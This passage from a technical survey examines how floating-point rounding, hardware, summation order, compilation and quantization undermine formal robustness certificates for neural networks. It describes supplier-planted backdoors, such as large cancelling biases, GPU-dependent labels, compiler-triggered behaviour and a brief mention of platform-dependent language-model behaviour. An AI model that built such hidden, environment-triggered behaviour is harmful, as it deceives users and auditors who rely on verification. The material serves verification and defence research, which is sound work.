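A short calculation shows why the radii are so small. Suppose that the certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, but the real margin actually falls by at most s per unit of distance between x and x′, and that rounding moves any margin by at most E. Write m for the real margin and m̂ for the computed one. The certifier accepts x only if m̂(x) > L·ε. If the class changes at x′, then m̂(x′) ≤ 0, so m(x′) ≤ E. The real margin at x is then at most E + s·ε, and the computed one at most 2E + s·ε. Both conditions on m̂(x) can hold only if

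L·ε < 2E + s·ε, or ε < 2E / (L − s).

With L = 2, s = 1 and E = 10⁻⁶, rounding can refute only certificates with a radius below 2 × 10⁻⁶. At larger radii, the certifier's overestimate of the network's sensitivity outweighs the rounding error. A complete verifier has no such overestimate, which is why Jia and Rinard could refute MIPVerify's certificates at a radius of 0.1.

Radii of 10⁻⁶ do not matter in practice for images stored with 8 bits per pixel, because two different images of this kind are at least 1/255 (about 0.004) apart and so cannot form one of Murray's float32 pairs. The larger float16 radii exceed this distance.

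Murray therefore designed the second search to answer what an ordinary user would want to know. It used unaltered 8-bit test images and the radii at which Tobler and colleagues had evaluated the models (0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10). For each certified image, it searched within the radius for another 8-bit image that the float32 network classifies differently. The attack took 200 steps towards the boundary from each of five starting points and rounded every intermediate image to the 8-bit grid before testing it.

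The search found no counterexamples, although the certifier covers roughly 22,500 test images across the three datasets. It could have missed some, since it follows gradients and does not try every image. Still, this is the best available evidence that certificates for normally trained float32 classifiers remain valid in ordinary use. Murray points out that they hold only because the rounding errors happen to be tiny, which the certifier never checks.

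### The same models with large cancelling biases

Murray then gave the same models the huge cancelling biases described earlier, as an attacker who controls the parameters could. The certifier uses only the weight matrices and the scores computed for x. The biases leave the weight matrices unchanged and barely alter the scores, so the certifier issued nearly the same certificates as before. It still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 MNIST test images.

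This time the search over 8-bit images found counterexamples on all three models.

| Model | Radius | Added bias | Refuted certificates, original model | Refuted certificates, biased model | Share of the biased model's certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1 million | 0 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 3 million | 0 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 4 million | 0 | 370 | 7.9% |

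In the calculation above, E becomes a million times larger while L and s stay almost the same, so the limit on refutable radii rises from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 2, far beyond the standard radii. There may be more false certificates than the table lists, because the search is incomplete.

The change is hard to detect from test accuracy, which barely moved for the MNIST model and fell by less than two percentage points for each of the other two. Anyone who looked at the parameters would notice a bias of a million, but an attacker could try to spread it over many layers, as Zombori and colleagues did with their huge weight. Murray's certifier, covered later, adds an allowance for rounding and rejects every certificate that these searches refuted.

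This result is stronger than Jia and Rinard's in two ways. It refutes certificates for unaltered test images at radii fixed in advance, and the certifier uses exact arithmetic, so only the network's execution can cause the failures. But it requires control over the network's parameters, whereas Jia and Rinard's attack on MIPVerify required control only over the inputs.

### Adding a safety buffer

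A user could leave room for error by verifying a radius of 0.1 but claiming only 0.09999, or by accepting a certificate only if the margin stays above a small threshold. Either precaution would probably work for normally trained networks in float32, but neither gives a guarantee.

In the one-number example, where the margin is x − 0.5, any input certified for a radius of 0.1 has a margin above 10⁻⁵ everywhere within a radius of 0.09999. A rounding error of 10⁻⁶ therefore cannot make the margin negative. The buffer works here because the margin grows steadily with distance from the boundary, but a proof for the larger radius guarantees only that the margin stays positive. The earlier network that computes only 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is an extreme case. Its output does not depend on the input, so a verifier can prove that the output is at least 1/2 for any radius, yet in float32 this claim is false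 even at radius zero.

Subtracting a larger constant does not solve the problem because the size of the error depends on the model, as with the computed radii in the previous section. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier that an attacker can still fool after the user subtracts 0.1.

A threshold on the margin addresses rounding more directly, and is safe if it is at least twice the largest rounding error in any score. In Jia and Rinard's attack on MIPVerify, the largest starting margin that the search overcame was 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. A threshold of 0.001 would have ruled out all 82 successes and rejected very few certificates for ordinary images. The 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ figure may overstate the effect of rounding, because the random changes could also have lowered the real margin in cases where the solver had run out of time.

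But a threshold that suits one network may be far too small for another, even if both networks assign the same classes to all inputs. Multiplying the weights and biases of the last layer by 1,024 makes every margin 1,024 times larger, and the rounding errors grow with them. A margin of 10⁻⁵ becomes about 0.01 and passes a threshold of 0.001, although it is no safer. The tolerance Ladner and colleagues used at VNN-COMP 2026 has the same weakness. If a network's scores were all 1,000 times larger, a counterexample that misses by an acceptable 10⁻⁵ would miss by 0.01 and count as wrong.

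An attacker who knows the buffer can design the network around it. With Murray's method, the attacker would increase the biases until the rounding errors exceeded the threshold. The biases can only grow so far, because rounding affects every input and large enough biases would make the network useless. The switch built by Zombori and colleagues has no such limit, because normal images never trigger it. They describe it as having two distinct positions rather than giving a small push over a decision boundary, and a buffer meant to absorb small pushes would not stop it.

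Jia and Rinard conclude that tuning parameters in this way cannot repair a verifier that ignores rounding. A threshold is safe only if it exceeds a proven bound on the rounding error for every input in the region, and that bound must be derived from the network's parameters and execution environment.

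## Networks built to change behaviour with the hardware or the order of addition

The attacks in the previous section search for an input on which rounding changes the class. Someone who designs the network can instead build it so that the same weights classify the same images correctly in one execution environment and wrongly in another. Szász and colleagues built such networks to test verifiers. Their theory starts from a sum of constants, the simplest calculation that shows the effect.

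### Interval arithmetic covers one order at a time

Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic with outward rounding always gives an interval containing the exact sum, whatever order the verifier adds the terms in. The interval also contains the sum that a deployed program computes, provided the program uses the same order and number format, because rounding never makes the smaller of two numbers the larger. At each addition, the program's two numbers lie within the verifier's two intervals, so the program's rounded result lies within the new interval.

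Interval arithmetic is therefore practically sound for a program that adds in a fixed, known order. If the order can vary, the interval may miss a possible output, as it did for the earlier sum 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1. The proof by Szász and colleagues uses (1 + 1) + 2²⁴. The float32 interval for this sum contains only 2²⁴ + 2, but a program that computes (2²⁴ + 1) + 1 returns 2²⁴. They give similar examples for every IEEE rounding mode.

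More elaborate bound propagation has the same problem. When every term is a constant, the linear expressions in CROWN and DeepPoly reduce to the sum itself, which the verifier still has to evaluate in some order. DeepZ, a related verifier, also widens its intervals slightly at each addition to allow for rounding in the deployed network. This widening is enough for the example with two ones, but not for nine ones followed by 2²⁴. In that case, DeepZ's lower bound is still above 2²⁴, but a program that starts with the large number returns 2²⁴.

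### Why sorting the terms does not help

A verifier that knew which orders of addition give the lowest and highest totals could use the first to compute its lower bound and the second to compute its upper bound. Szász and colleagues show that sorting the terms does not always find these orders. Their example is 2²⁴, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.25. Adding from largest to smallest gives 2²⁴ + 6, because float32 rounds up at every step. Adding from smallest to largest gives 2²⁴ + 4, because the three small terms first combine exactly into 3.75. Largest-first therefore does not always give the lowest total. Smallest-first does not either, since 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ + 2 in that order and 2²⁴ in the opposite order.

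An interval computed in the wrong order may still be wide enough to contain the lowest total, as in the example with 1.25, but it may not be. Adding 2²⁴ − 1, 5 and 2 from largest to smallest is exact at every step, so the interval contains only 2²⁴ + 6. If a program adds the 2 before the 5, both additions produce ties that round down, and the program returns 2²⁴ + 4.

Szász and colleagues conjecture that finding the order with the lowest or highest result is NP-hard in general, which would mean that no fast method exists unless many other problems thought to be hard are easy too. They point to a similar problem in *Linear-Time Approximation Algorithms for Computing Numerical Summation with Provably Small Errors*, where Kao and Wang looked for the order with the smallest worst-case error bound. That bound is the unit roundoff times the sum of the absolute values of all the intermediate totals.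 For 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, these values add up to 1, while for 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ they add up to nearly 17 million. Kao and Wang proved that finding the best order is NP-hard when the terms have mixed signs, as a neuron's products usually do. Their proof does not carry over directly, because a verifier needs the order with the most extreme result rather than the one with the smallest error bound.

Even if the conjecture is true, a verifier does not need to find the order of addition that gives the most extreme result. The worst-case bound given earlier, nu/(1 − nu) times the sum of the absolute products, already covers every order, and Murray uses a bound of this kind. The bound can be loose, but computing it takes little more work than computing the sum itself. Where the number format is known and the hardware performs standard additions, Szász and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic in believing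 that practically sound verification will require a prohibitive amount of computation without strong assumptions about the execution environment.

### Sums that depend on the order

The hardest of the sums that Szász and colleagues used in their test networks is

1 + 1 + … + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴, with 512 ones.

Adding from left to right in float32 gives the exact answer, 512. If 2²⁴ comes first, rounding removes each 1 as it is added, and the answer is 0. If 2²⁴ comes in the middle, the sum includes the 1s before it but loses most of those after it. In float64, 2⁵³ has the same effect.

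A verifier that adds from left to right gets an interval containing only 512, even though 0 is also possible. To include 0, it must add the huge number first or second. If it added the 513 positive terms in a random order, the chance of this would be 2 in 513, or about 0.4%. The any-order bound does include 0, because the absolute values add up to about 2²⁵. This allows for an error of just over 1,000, so the result could lie anywhere between roughly −500 and 1,500.

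A medium sum replaces the 1s with 512 small fractions that add up to 2. Interval arithmetic then gives an interval that includes 0 for every order of the positive terms except left to right.

The easiest sum for verifiers is 15 in exact arithmetic, but an ordinary left-to-right calculation gives 0. The network built around it works properly only when the sum comes out as 0, so it misbehaves in exact arithmetic, and a theoretically sound verifier must reject it. The networks with the medium and hard sums work properly in exact arithmetic and misbehave only if the sum comes out as 0.

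A fourth sum, the familiar 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, detects the number format (0 in float32, 1 in float64).

### The same network at 98% and at 0.11%

Szász and colleagues used these sums in copies of an MNIST classifier with an accuracy of 98.11%. When a sum takes the chosen value, the network changes every predicted digit to another one, and accuracy falls to 0.11%. Accuracy stays above zero because the change corrects a few of the original mistakes.

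The format-dependent sum worked as intended. One network scored 98.11% in float64 and 0.11% in float32, and another did the reverse.

For the other sums, they ran the networks in eight environments on a single computer. The environments varied by machine-learning library (PyTorch or Flux), processor (CPU or GPU) and batch size (1 or 10 images).

| Library and processor | Easy sum, batch of 1 | Easy sum, batch of 10 | Medium sum, batch of 1 | Medium sum, batch of 10 |
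|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |

With the easy sum, changing only the batch size switched the network between working and failing in three of the four rows. The medium sum caused a failure in one of the eight environments. The hard sum caused none, so that network scored 98.11% in all eight.

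### What the verifiers certified

Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers on the networks, using the first 100 MNIST test images and a radius of 0.1. Complete verifiers certify 97 of these images for the original classifier. For the altered networks, the correct number is 0 if a certificate must hold in every environment. The table shows how many images each verifier certified.

| Verifier | How it handles its own rounding | Format-dependent sum | Easy sum | Medium sum | Hard sum |
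|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | Rounds interval bounds outward | 97 | 0 | 97 | 97 |
| MN-BaB | Adds a small constant in some places | 97 | 0 | 97 | 97 |
| β-CROWN | Ignores it | 97 | 0 | 97 | 97 |
| GCP-CROWN | Ignores it | 97 | 0 | 97 | 97 |
| DeepPoly | Widens its intervals | 96 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| DeepZ | Widens its intervals | 94 | 0 | 0 | 94 |
| RefinePoly | As DeepPoly, then a mixed-integer solver | 97 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
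| RefineZono | As DeepZ, then a mixed-integer solver | 97 | 0 | 0 | 97 |

Every verifier missed the format-dependent sum and the hard sum. In those columns, the verifiers gave almost the same results as for the original classifier. β-CROWN gave the same results in three configurations (float32 on a CPU, float64 on a CPU, and float64 on a GPU).

The zeros may not hold for other orders of addition, because nothing in these verifiers guarantees that they cover those orders. MIPVerify and MN-BaB rejected the network with the easy sum because their own calculations happened to use an order that made it misclassify even the unaltered images. Szász and colleagues attribute the four correct results on the medium sum to wider intervals, or perhaps to a lucky order of addition.

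The column of failures for the format-dependent sum is the stronger evidence of the two. Nearly all the verifiers in this test computed in float64, while float32 is a common format for running networks, so this mismatch can easily occur in practice. It also requires no change in the order of addition. Szász and colleagues write that the underlying problem is the varying order, not rounding error, but their clearest result depends on rounding in a single fixed order.

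The entry in that column for the float32 version of β-CROWN has a different explanation. That version was run on the network that misbehaves in float64. The same network also misbehaves in exact arithmetic, where the sum is 1, so the certificates are false even for the theoretical network.

With the hard sum, the certificates held in all eight environments. They are false only for an environment that can add the huge number before nearly all the ones, and Szász and colleagues found no such environment. They argue that verifiers should reject the network anyway, because listing every order that a complex system might use is very hard. That is a reasonable standard for verifiers, but the result shows a gap in what verifiers cover, not a failure of a running network.

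They also tested the verifiers on the older network by Zombori and colleagues, which exploits rounding inside the verifier. MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly missed the network's hidden switch, while GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, DeepZ and the float64 versions of β-CROWN detected it. The verifiers that detected it are therefore less exposed to errors in their own arithmetic, but this did not protect them from a difference between the theoretical network and the deployed one.

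Szász and colleagues admit that their networks are easy to spot, because they contain very large weights and the added sums do not depend on the input. They were making a theoretical point and largely ignored what a real attack would require. They suggest that an attacker could make the changes harder to detect, but did not test this.

### Classifiers whose label depends on the GPU

Möller and colleagues built a classifier that behaves normally except that its label for one chosen image depends on the model of GPU. This is harder to notice than a network that gets nearly every image wrong in its final environment, which would fail the first test anyone ran there.

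Möller and colleagues altered three widely used image classifiers, ResNet-18, EfficientNetV2-S and a vision transformer, which sort photographs from ImageNet, a dataset far larger and more varied than MNIST. They tested four NVIDIA GPUs (the H100, A100, A40 and Quadro RTX 6000) and a virtualised partition of an A100. For each pair of devices, they made 100 attempts, each with a randomly drawn image and a fresh copy of the classifier. An attempt succeeded if the two devices gave the image different labels and the classifier kept at least 95% of its original performance.

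In float32, average success rates were between 94% and 100%, except that no attempt with ResNet-18 could succeed on the pair made up of the A100 and its partition, because both gave identical bits. In float16 and bfloat16, almost every attempt on the other pairs succeeded. The altered classifiers kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance, so an ordinary accuracy test would be unlikely to reveal the change.

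Float32 greatly reduced accidental differences in the language-model tests by Yuan and colleagues described earlier, but it offered little protection here. Higher precision makes the differences between GPUs smaller, but an attacker can compensate by moving the chosen image closer to the decision boundary.

Möller and colleagues also tried harder goals, such as making a classifier give the wrong label on one type of GPU and the right label on all the others. This succeeded in 64% to 99% of attempts, depending on the classifier and the GPU. Controlling several unrelated images in one classifier was less reliable. The success rate fell as the number of images grew, but stayed above 50% for up to four.

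To find out where the differences arose, they ran the first layers of a classifier on one GPU, copied the intermediate result to another, and finished the calculation there. In ResNet-18 and EfficientNetV2-S, small differences built up over many layers. In the vision transformer, most of the difference came from the first layer, which is its only convolution. On some pairs of GPUs this layer gave identical results, yet the attack succeeded just as often, because tiny differences in later layers were enough. Making one layer reproducible would therefore not remove the risk. The ResNet-18 exception suggests that the whole calculation has to match bit for bit.

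Möller and colleagues did not formally verify any of these classifiers, so their results include no false certificates. Even in exact arithmetic, a verifier would probably not have certified the chosen images at any useful radius, because a decision boundary lies very close to them. But a user who does not know which image the attacker chose would not know which one to check. The networks built by Szász and colleagues differ in that an image can have a large margin in exact arithmetic and still get the wrong class.

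Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) found in *FLOATDOOR* that a supplier can also make a language model's behaviour depend on the platform it runs on.

### Which defences worked

Möller and colleagues tested four defences on the classifiers they had altered. The most effective was a little further training, because the disagreement between GPUs depended on precisely set weights and even a small change to them could remove it. After a single training step on 256 ordinary images, the GPUs still disagreed in 5.98% of the cases where the alteration had worked for the vision transformer, 0.34% for ResNet-18 and none for EfficientNetV2-S. After three steps, the figure was below 1% for all three models.

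Changing the batch size was an unreliable defence. Depending on the classifier, the GPUs and the batch size, the attack's success rate stayed near 100%, fell to about 50% or 20%, or dropped almost to zero. A user cannot tell in advance which will happen. Running a float32 classifier partly in a 16-bit format helped more, but the GPUs still disagreed in about 25% of cases for the vision transformer, 20% for EfficientNetV2-S and 10% for ResNet-18.

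Adding random noise to the input had little effect until the noise reached about 1,000 times the spacing between neighbouring floating-point numbers, after which the success rate fell quickly. For a float32 value near 1, this is about 0.0001, much less than one brightness step in an 8-bit image. Slightly stronger noise might therefore be a defence that needs little computation, as long as it does not reduce accuracy.

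The attackers in these tests had not prepared for the defences. An attacker who expected a certain batch size or further training might make the change more durable, so the defences may work less well against a determined opponent than they did here.

Further training changes the weights, so a certificate for the old network does not apply to the new one. A user who wants the protection of both training and verification has to train first and verify afterwards.

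These figures do not apply to the networks of Szász and colleagues, which do not rely on placing an image near a boundary. More direct checks for those networks include looking for unusually large weights, testing the network in its final environment, and using a verifier that allows for rounding error under every order of addition. Murray's certifier issued no certificates for the models to which Murray added huge cancelling biases, which is safe given how large their rounding errors are.

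### Who could do this

All these attacks require control over the weights, so the most plausible attacker is whoever supplies them. This could be a company that sells a trained model, someone who uploads one to a public site such as Hugging Face, or an intruder who replaces the file before the user downloads it. Someone who can only send inputs to a finished network cannot build this behaviour into it. Shanmugavelu and colleagues did change labels by running other work on the same GPU, but only for inputs already close to a decision boundary.

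The supplier must also know a lot about where the network will run. Möller and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim uses several types of GPU. Loose and colleagues assume access to a machine like the victim's. Both assumptions are plausible because a few types of GPU are very common and anyone can rent them from a cloud provider. Predicting the exact calculation is harder. Möller and colleagues processed one image at a time and used GPUs from a single manufacturer. A busy server changes its batch sizes, and a library update can replace the kernels, so an attack prepared for one environment may stop working or take effect where the attacker did not intend.

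A supplier who wants to plant hidden behaviour has simpler options, such as a network that responds to a particular mark in the image. Tying the behaviour to the environment is mainly useful when the user checks the network on one system and runs it on another. A company might test a model on a small development machine and deploy it on larger GPUs. If the company later reran a misclassified image on the development machine, the model would label it correctly. An outside auditor with different hardware would also have difficulty reproducing the error.

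Formal verification is an extreme case of checking a network in one place and running it in another, because the check is done in idealised arithmetic that no deployed machine uses. A sound and complete verifier can find a change in behaviour triggered by a mark in the image, as long as the region it searches includes images with that mark. If the trigger is the execution environment, such as the hardware or the order of addition, a verifier that considers only the theoretical network can search the whole region and find nothing wrong.

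The risk is much smaller for an organisation that trains its own network from scratch, because no outsider chooses the weights. A certificate that ignores the execution environment may be reliable for a normally trained network, but it is weak evidence about one from an untrusted supplier.

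## Changes made by compilers after verification

A verifier usually reads a network from an ONNX file, but the deployed program seldom runs that file's operations one by one. A deep learning compiler first translates the network into faster code for a particular processor. Widely used compilers include PyTorch's built-in compiler, Apache TVM, Google's XLA and NVIDIA's TensorRT. ONNX Runtime, which the organisers of VNN-COMP 2026 used to check counterexamples, can also rewrite a network before running it. The deployed program can therefore differ from the verified network even if nobody has tampered with the weights.

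### What a compiler changes

According to *Revealing Compiler-Platform Interaction Issues in Deep Learning Pipelines through Cross-Layer Constraints* (2026), compilers that read ONNX files generally check that the file is valid, rewrite the network several times to make it faster, and then generate code for the target processor. The last two stages can change the arithmetic.

Compilers often fuse several operations into a single kernel. A kernel that computes both a weighted sum and the ReLU after it, for example, keeps the sum on the chip instead of writing it to memory. In a 16-bit network, this can change the rounding, because separate kernels round each intermediate result to 16 bits when they store it, while a fused kernel may keep it in float32 until the end.

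A compiler also computes in advance anything that does not depend on the input. In image classifiers, this often removes batch normalization, a layer that subtracts a mean μ from each weighted sum, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a scale γ and adds a shift β. These four numbers no longer change after training, so for a neuron with one input,

γ(wx + b − μ)/σ + β = (γw/σ)x + (γ(b − μ)/σ + β).

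The compiler computes the new weight γw/σ and the new bias once and deletes the normalization layer. It must round both numbers to store them, so the compiled network has slightly different parameters and would differ from the original even in exact arithmetic.

The compiler may also choose the kernels, which determine the summation order. It may change the number format too, for instance by computing in float32 what the developer wrote in bfloat16. The next section covers a more drastic format change, conversion to 8-bit integers.

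### A simplification that changes the result

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng et al., 2025) describes a model with two operations, a weighted sum followed by normalization, which together compute ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1. The compiler TVM merged them into 0.1x + 0.2.

The two expressions are equal in algebra but not always in float32. At x = 2, the original program adds 0.2 and 0.3, which rounds to exactly 0.5, then subtracts 0.1 and gets about 0.400000006, the float32 number closest to 0.4. In the compiled version, the compiler has already subtracted 0.1 from 0.3 to get a single bias. Float32 cannot represent 0.1 or 0.3 exactly, and if the compiler subtracts them in float32, the bias rounds to about 0.200000018, one step above the float32 number closest to 0.2. With this bias, the compiled program returns about 0.400000036, one step above the original result.

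A single step is harmless here, but in a large network the compiler may rewrite many layers.

### Three kinds of equivalence

Chen and colleagues define three ways in which a compiled program C can be equivalent to the original program M:

- **Same scores:** M(x) = C(x) for every possible input x.
- **Same decision:** argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) for every possible input x.
- **Same decision on sampled inputs:** argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) for every x in a finite sample.

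If the two programs make the same decision on every input in a certified region, a certificate that is true of M is also true of C. Agreement on a sample is not enough, because the certificate also covers inputs outside it. But M also rounds, so a certificate that is true only in real arithmetic is not true of M, and it would not be true of C even if the two programs produced identical scores.

Chen and colleagues compared M and C for three image classifiers, using PyTorch's compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime on a CPU and a GPU. In all 18 combinations, the scores on 100 random test images differed slightly but the decisions agreed. The paper reports that the largest difference in each combination was between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶. The smallest of these values are hard to reconcile with float32, whose numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart. The published table gives logarithms, and if they are natural logarithms,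 the largest differences range from about 0.00001 to 0.002.

If a network makes the same decisions before and after compilation on 100 inputs, that is weak evidence that it does so on all inputs. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if compilation changed the decision on 1% of inputs, a sample of 100 would include none of them 37% of the time. Chen and colleagues later compared decisions on full test sets of 10,000 images. For normally trained classifiers, between 99.94% and 100% of decisions stayed the same, so compilation changed up to six decisions per test set.

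### How the search found 31 affected models

Chen and colleagues also compiled 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face with PyTorch's compiler. They searched for inputs on which the compiled model made a different decision from the original, and found such inputs for 31 of the models. This result does not show what share of inputs compilation affects.

Chen and colleagues started from 100 ImageNet photographs. They altered each one by gradient descent to minimise the squared difference between the original model's two highest scores, which produced an artificial image on which two classes almost tie. They then checked whether the compiled model gave this image a different label. If it did, they replaced the least important pixels with random values for as long as the label still changed in at least 80% of trials. In one case, they could replace 25,373 pixels.

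The search refuted no certificates, because a sound verifier would not certify an image this close to a tie for any useful radius. The other 69 models may also be affected, since gradient descent can miss suitable images and the 80% requirement excludes some label changes.

Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker who trains a model can make it behave normally before compilation but respond to a hidden trigger afterwards.

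### Compiler faults

All these differences arise when a compiler works as intended. Compilers also have bugs, and bounds on rounding error do not cover the errors that bugs cause.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes bugs that had degraded the answers of its Claude language models. One involved XLA, which compiles models for Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) chips. The servers chose each next token from only the most likely ones, up to a total probability such as 0.99. The model computed probabilities in bfloat16, but XLA's default settings allowed it to run some steps in float32. The most likely token could then differ from one step to another, and it was sometimes left out of the selection.

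As a simplified example, suppose that one step computes the highest token probability as 0.4009 in float32, and a later step keeps only tokens with at least that probability. If the later step uses bfloat16, it rounds the same token's probability to about 0.4004 and discards the token.

When Anthropic's engineers corrected the mismatch and removed their workaround for the missing token, they exposed a separate fault in XLA's approximate top-k operation, a fast way to find the k most likely tokens. The operation sometimes returned completely wrong results. InfoQ (2025) reports that the fault affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic rolled back the change, switched to an exact top-k operation and increased the precision of the calculation.

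The postmortem involves two kinds of error. A verifier could allow for the difference between bfloat16 and float32, but no rounding allowance covers an operation that returns the wrong tokens. The postmortem concerns no formally verified property, so neither error shows a certificate to be false.

Many such faults can escape even very large test suites. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing effort at Google that led to fixes for more than 142 bugs in the TPU version of XLA, most of which produced wrong numbers without any error message. The compiler already had nearly 200,000 test cases, and running them all once involved more than a million runs on different hardware.

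A quarter of the bugs were in the code that simplifies and rewrites the network. One rewrite replaced the running total of a repeated constant c with c, 2c, 3c and so on. If a program first converted 1.75 to an integer and back, which gives 1, the rewrite skipped the conversion, so the compiled program returned 1.75, 3.5 and so on instead of 1, 2 and so on.

Extra precision can also make a result wrong. Some programs measure rounding error by converting a float32 number x to float16 and back, then subtracting the result from x. For x = 0.1, the difference should be about 0.000024. XLA kept the values in float32 and skipped both conversions, so the difference was always 0. When engineers split the fused kernel to inspect it, the problem disappeared, because storing the intermediate values in 16 bits restored the rounding. A verifier that treats every value as a real number and ignores the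 conversions would also calculate 0, so its result would match the compiled program's instead of the result the developer intended.

### What the file formats leave open

Deciding whether a compiled network is correct requires an exact statement of what it should compute, and the usual file formats do not provide one. Cordeiro and colleagues call the resulting problem the implementation gap. They note that most publications assume that a proof about the ONNX version also holds for the implementation.

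ONNX has no formal semantics, or mathematical definition of what each operation computes. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation described convolution in one sentence, without a formula, and referred readers to libraries such as PyTorch for details of other operations. An ONNX file also does not specify the order of additions. VNN-LIB, the language verifier users write the property to prove in, also had no formal definition when Cordeiro and colleagues reviewed it in early 2025.

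Softmax turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. For scores of 100 and 99, e¹⁰⁰ is too large for float32. Many programs therefore subtract the largest score first and use e⁰ and e⁻¹, which gives the same probabilities in real arithmetic. Finding out whether a program does this requires reading its source code. The computed exponentials can also vary, because the IEEE standard recommends correct rounding for them but does not require it, and common libraries use different approximations.

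An alternative is to verify the program that runs. General software verifiers analyse code directly, but Cordeiro and colleagues report that these tools struggle with the size and complexity of neural network code. Neural network verifiers take a graph of layers as input, but compilers typically output machine code that has lost much of that structure.

### Testing the compiled program against the original

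In practice, engineers mostly run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. Cano and colleagues compare each fused kernel with an unfused version and, if the results differ, with a slower reference program. They tolerate small differences because a correct compiler may reorder additions, and they consider even a 5% false-alarm rate enough to destroy engineers' trust in the tests. Such tests are good at finding faults, but this tolerance lets through the small numerical changes that can overturn a result with a narrow margin.

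Li and colleagues estimate how often compilation changes a decision near a given input. Their method, ProCerDCL, draws random perturbations of the input within a chosen radius, runs the original and compiled programs on each, and counts the disagreements. It accepts if the results show that the probability of disagreement is at most a threshold θ, rejects if they show that it exceeds θ by a set amount, and otherwise gives no verdict. In the standard setting, the probabilities of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting are each at most 1%.

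The evaluation of ProCerDCL used 20 inputs from each of 21 classification tasks and two compilers, PyTorch's and TensorRT, for a total of 840 cases. With θ = 0.001, ProCerDCL accepted 817 cases, rejected 4 and gave no verdict on 19.

An acceptance is much weaker than a certificate. The method should accept even if one random perturbation in 2,000 changes the decision, and an attacker could search for that perturbation. Stricter thresholds also require many samples per input, at least about 12,400 for θ = 0.001 and about 129,000 for θ = 0.0001. No number of samples can establish a probability of zero.

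The radii in this test were large, because Li and colleagues chose them so that up to about 1% of perturbations would change the class. In a follow-up with four classifiers, they halved the radii, and all 199 inputs passed even at θ = 0.0001. This suggests the disagreements lie mostly near decision boundaries, as one would expect from rounding.

ProCerDCL can also detect faults, though not reliably.

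| Fault | Test decisions changed | Accepted (of 30 inputs) | No verdict | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong interpolation method, a documented TensorRT conversion bug | 52 of 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong result in an attention layer, a documented TensorRT conversion bug | 1,942 of 10,000 | 3 | 6 | 21 |
| Weights of one layer altered by 2%, a simulated fault | 0 of 1,000 | 26 | 4 | 0 |

The attention bug changed nearly a fifth of all test decisions, but three inputs still passed because it did not affect their neighbourhoods. A pass is therefore evidence only about the neighbourhood of that input and does not show that the compiler is correct.

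The method also assumes that a decision does not depend on the batch. Li and colleagues found that, under TensorRT, reducing the batch size from 256 to 1 changed 4 of an MNIST classifier's 25,088 decisions, so their verdicts apply only to the batch size they tested.

### Proving that compilation preserves behaviour

Translation validation uses a separate program after each rewrite to try to prove that the old and new versions of the network are equivalent, rather than relying on sampling. Chen and colleagues discuss a translation validation tool for MLIR, a framework for building compilers. They conclude that it cannot be applied directly to rounding differences because it handles only a limited set of rewrites and is mainly meant to find logic errors. Cano and colleagues mention related work that uses automated solvers to prove rewrites correct or verifies code generation in the proof assistant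 Lean.

Part of the difficulty is choosing what to prove. A tool that requires bit-identical results must reject many useful rewrites, including TVM's change from ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1 to 0.1x + 0.2. A tool could instead require equality only in real arithmetic, which would allow this change but give no information about rounding.

To show that the compiled program is robust, it would be enough to prove that compilation changes every score by less than half of the original program's smallest margin in the certified region. Chen and colleagues leave verifying such numerical differences to future work.

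The rounding bounds described earlier cover changes in the order of additions, but not new weights that the compiler calculates and rounds. A developer could avoid this problem by folding normalization into the weights before verification, so that the verifier and the compiler start from the same numbers.

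## Quantization after verification

Compilation usually changes a network's weights only by small rounding errors. Quantization changes them far more, because it replaces the network's numbers with ones from a much smaller set, such as the 256 values of an 8-bit integer. This saves memory, time and energy, and is standard practice on phones and embedded devices. Tesla, for example, designed its Autopilot Hardware 3.0 to run 8-bit networks, as Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) note in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*. Developers often quantize a network only after training it. If they verified it before quantizing it, the certificates describe weights that the device never uses.

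### Rounding to a grid

The simplest method picks a step size s and moves every weight w to the nearest multiple of s:

ŵ = s · round(w/s).

The device stores the integer round(w/s) for each weight w, and one step size s for each group of weights. Rounding changes a weight by at most s/2 if the integer fits the format. In floating point, the rounding error shrinks with the number, but here it can be as large for a small weight as for a large one, so small weights can become zero. Integers that do not fit are clamped to the nearest end of the range. With 8-bit integers from −128 to 127 and a step of 0.01, a weight of 1.5 becomes 1.27. Developers can avoid clamping by choosing a step large enough for the largest weight, but this rounds the other weights more coarsely.

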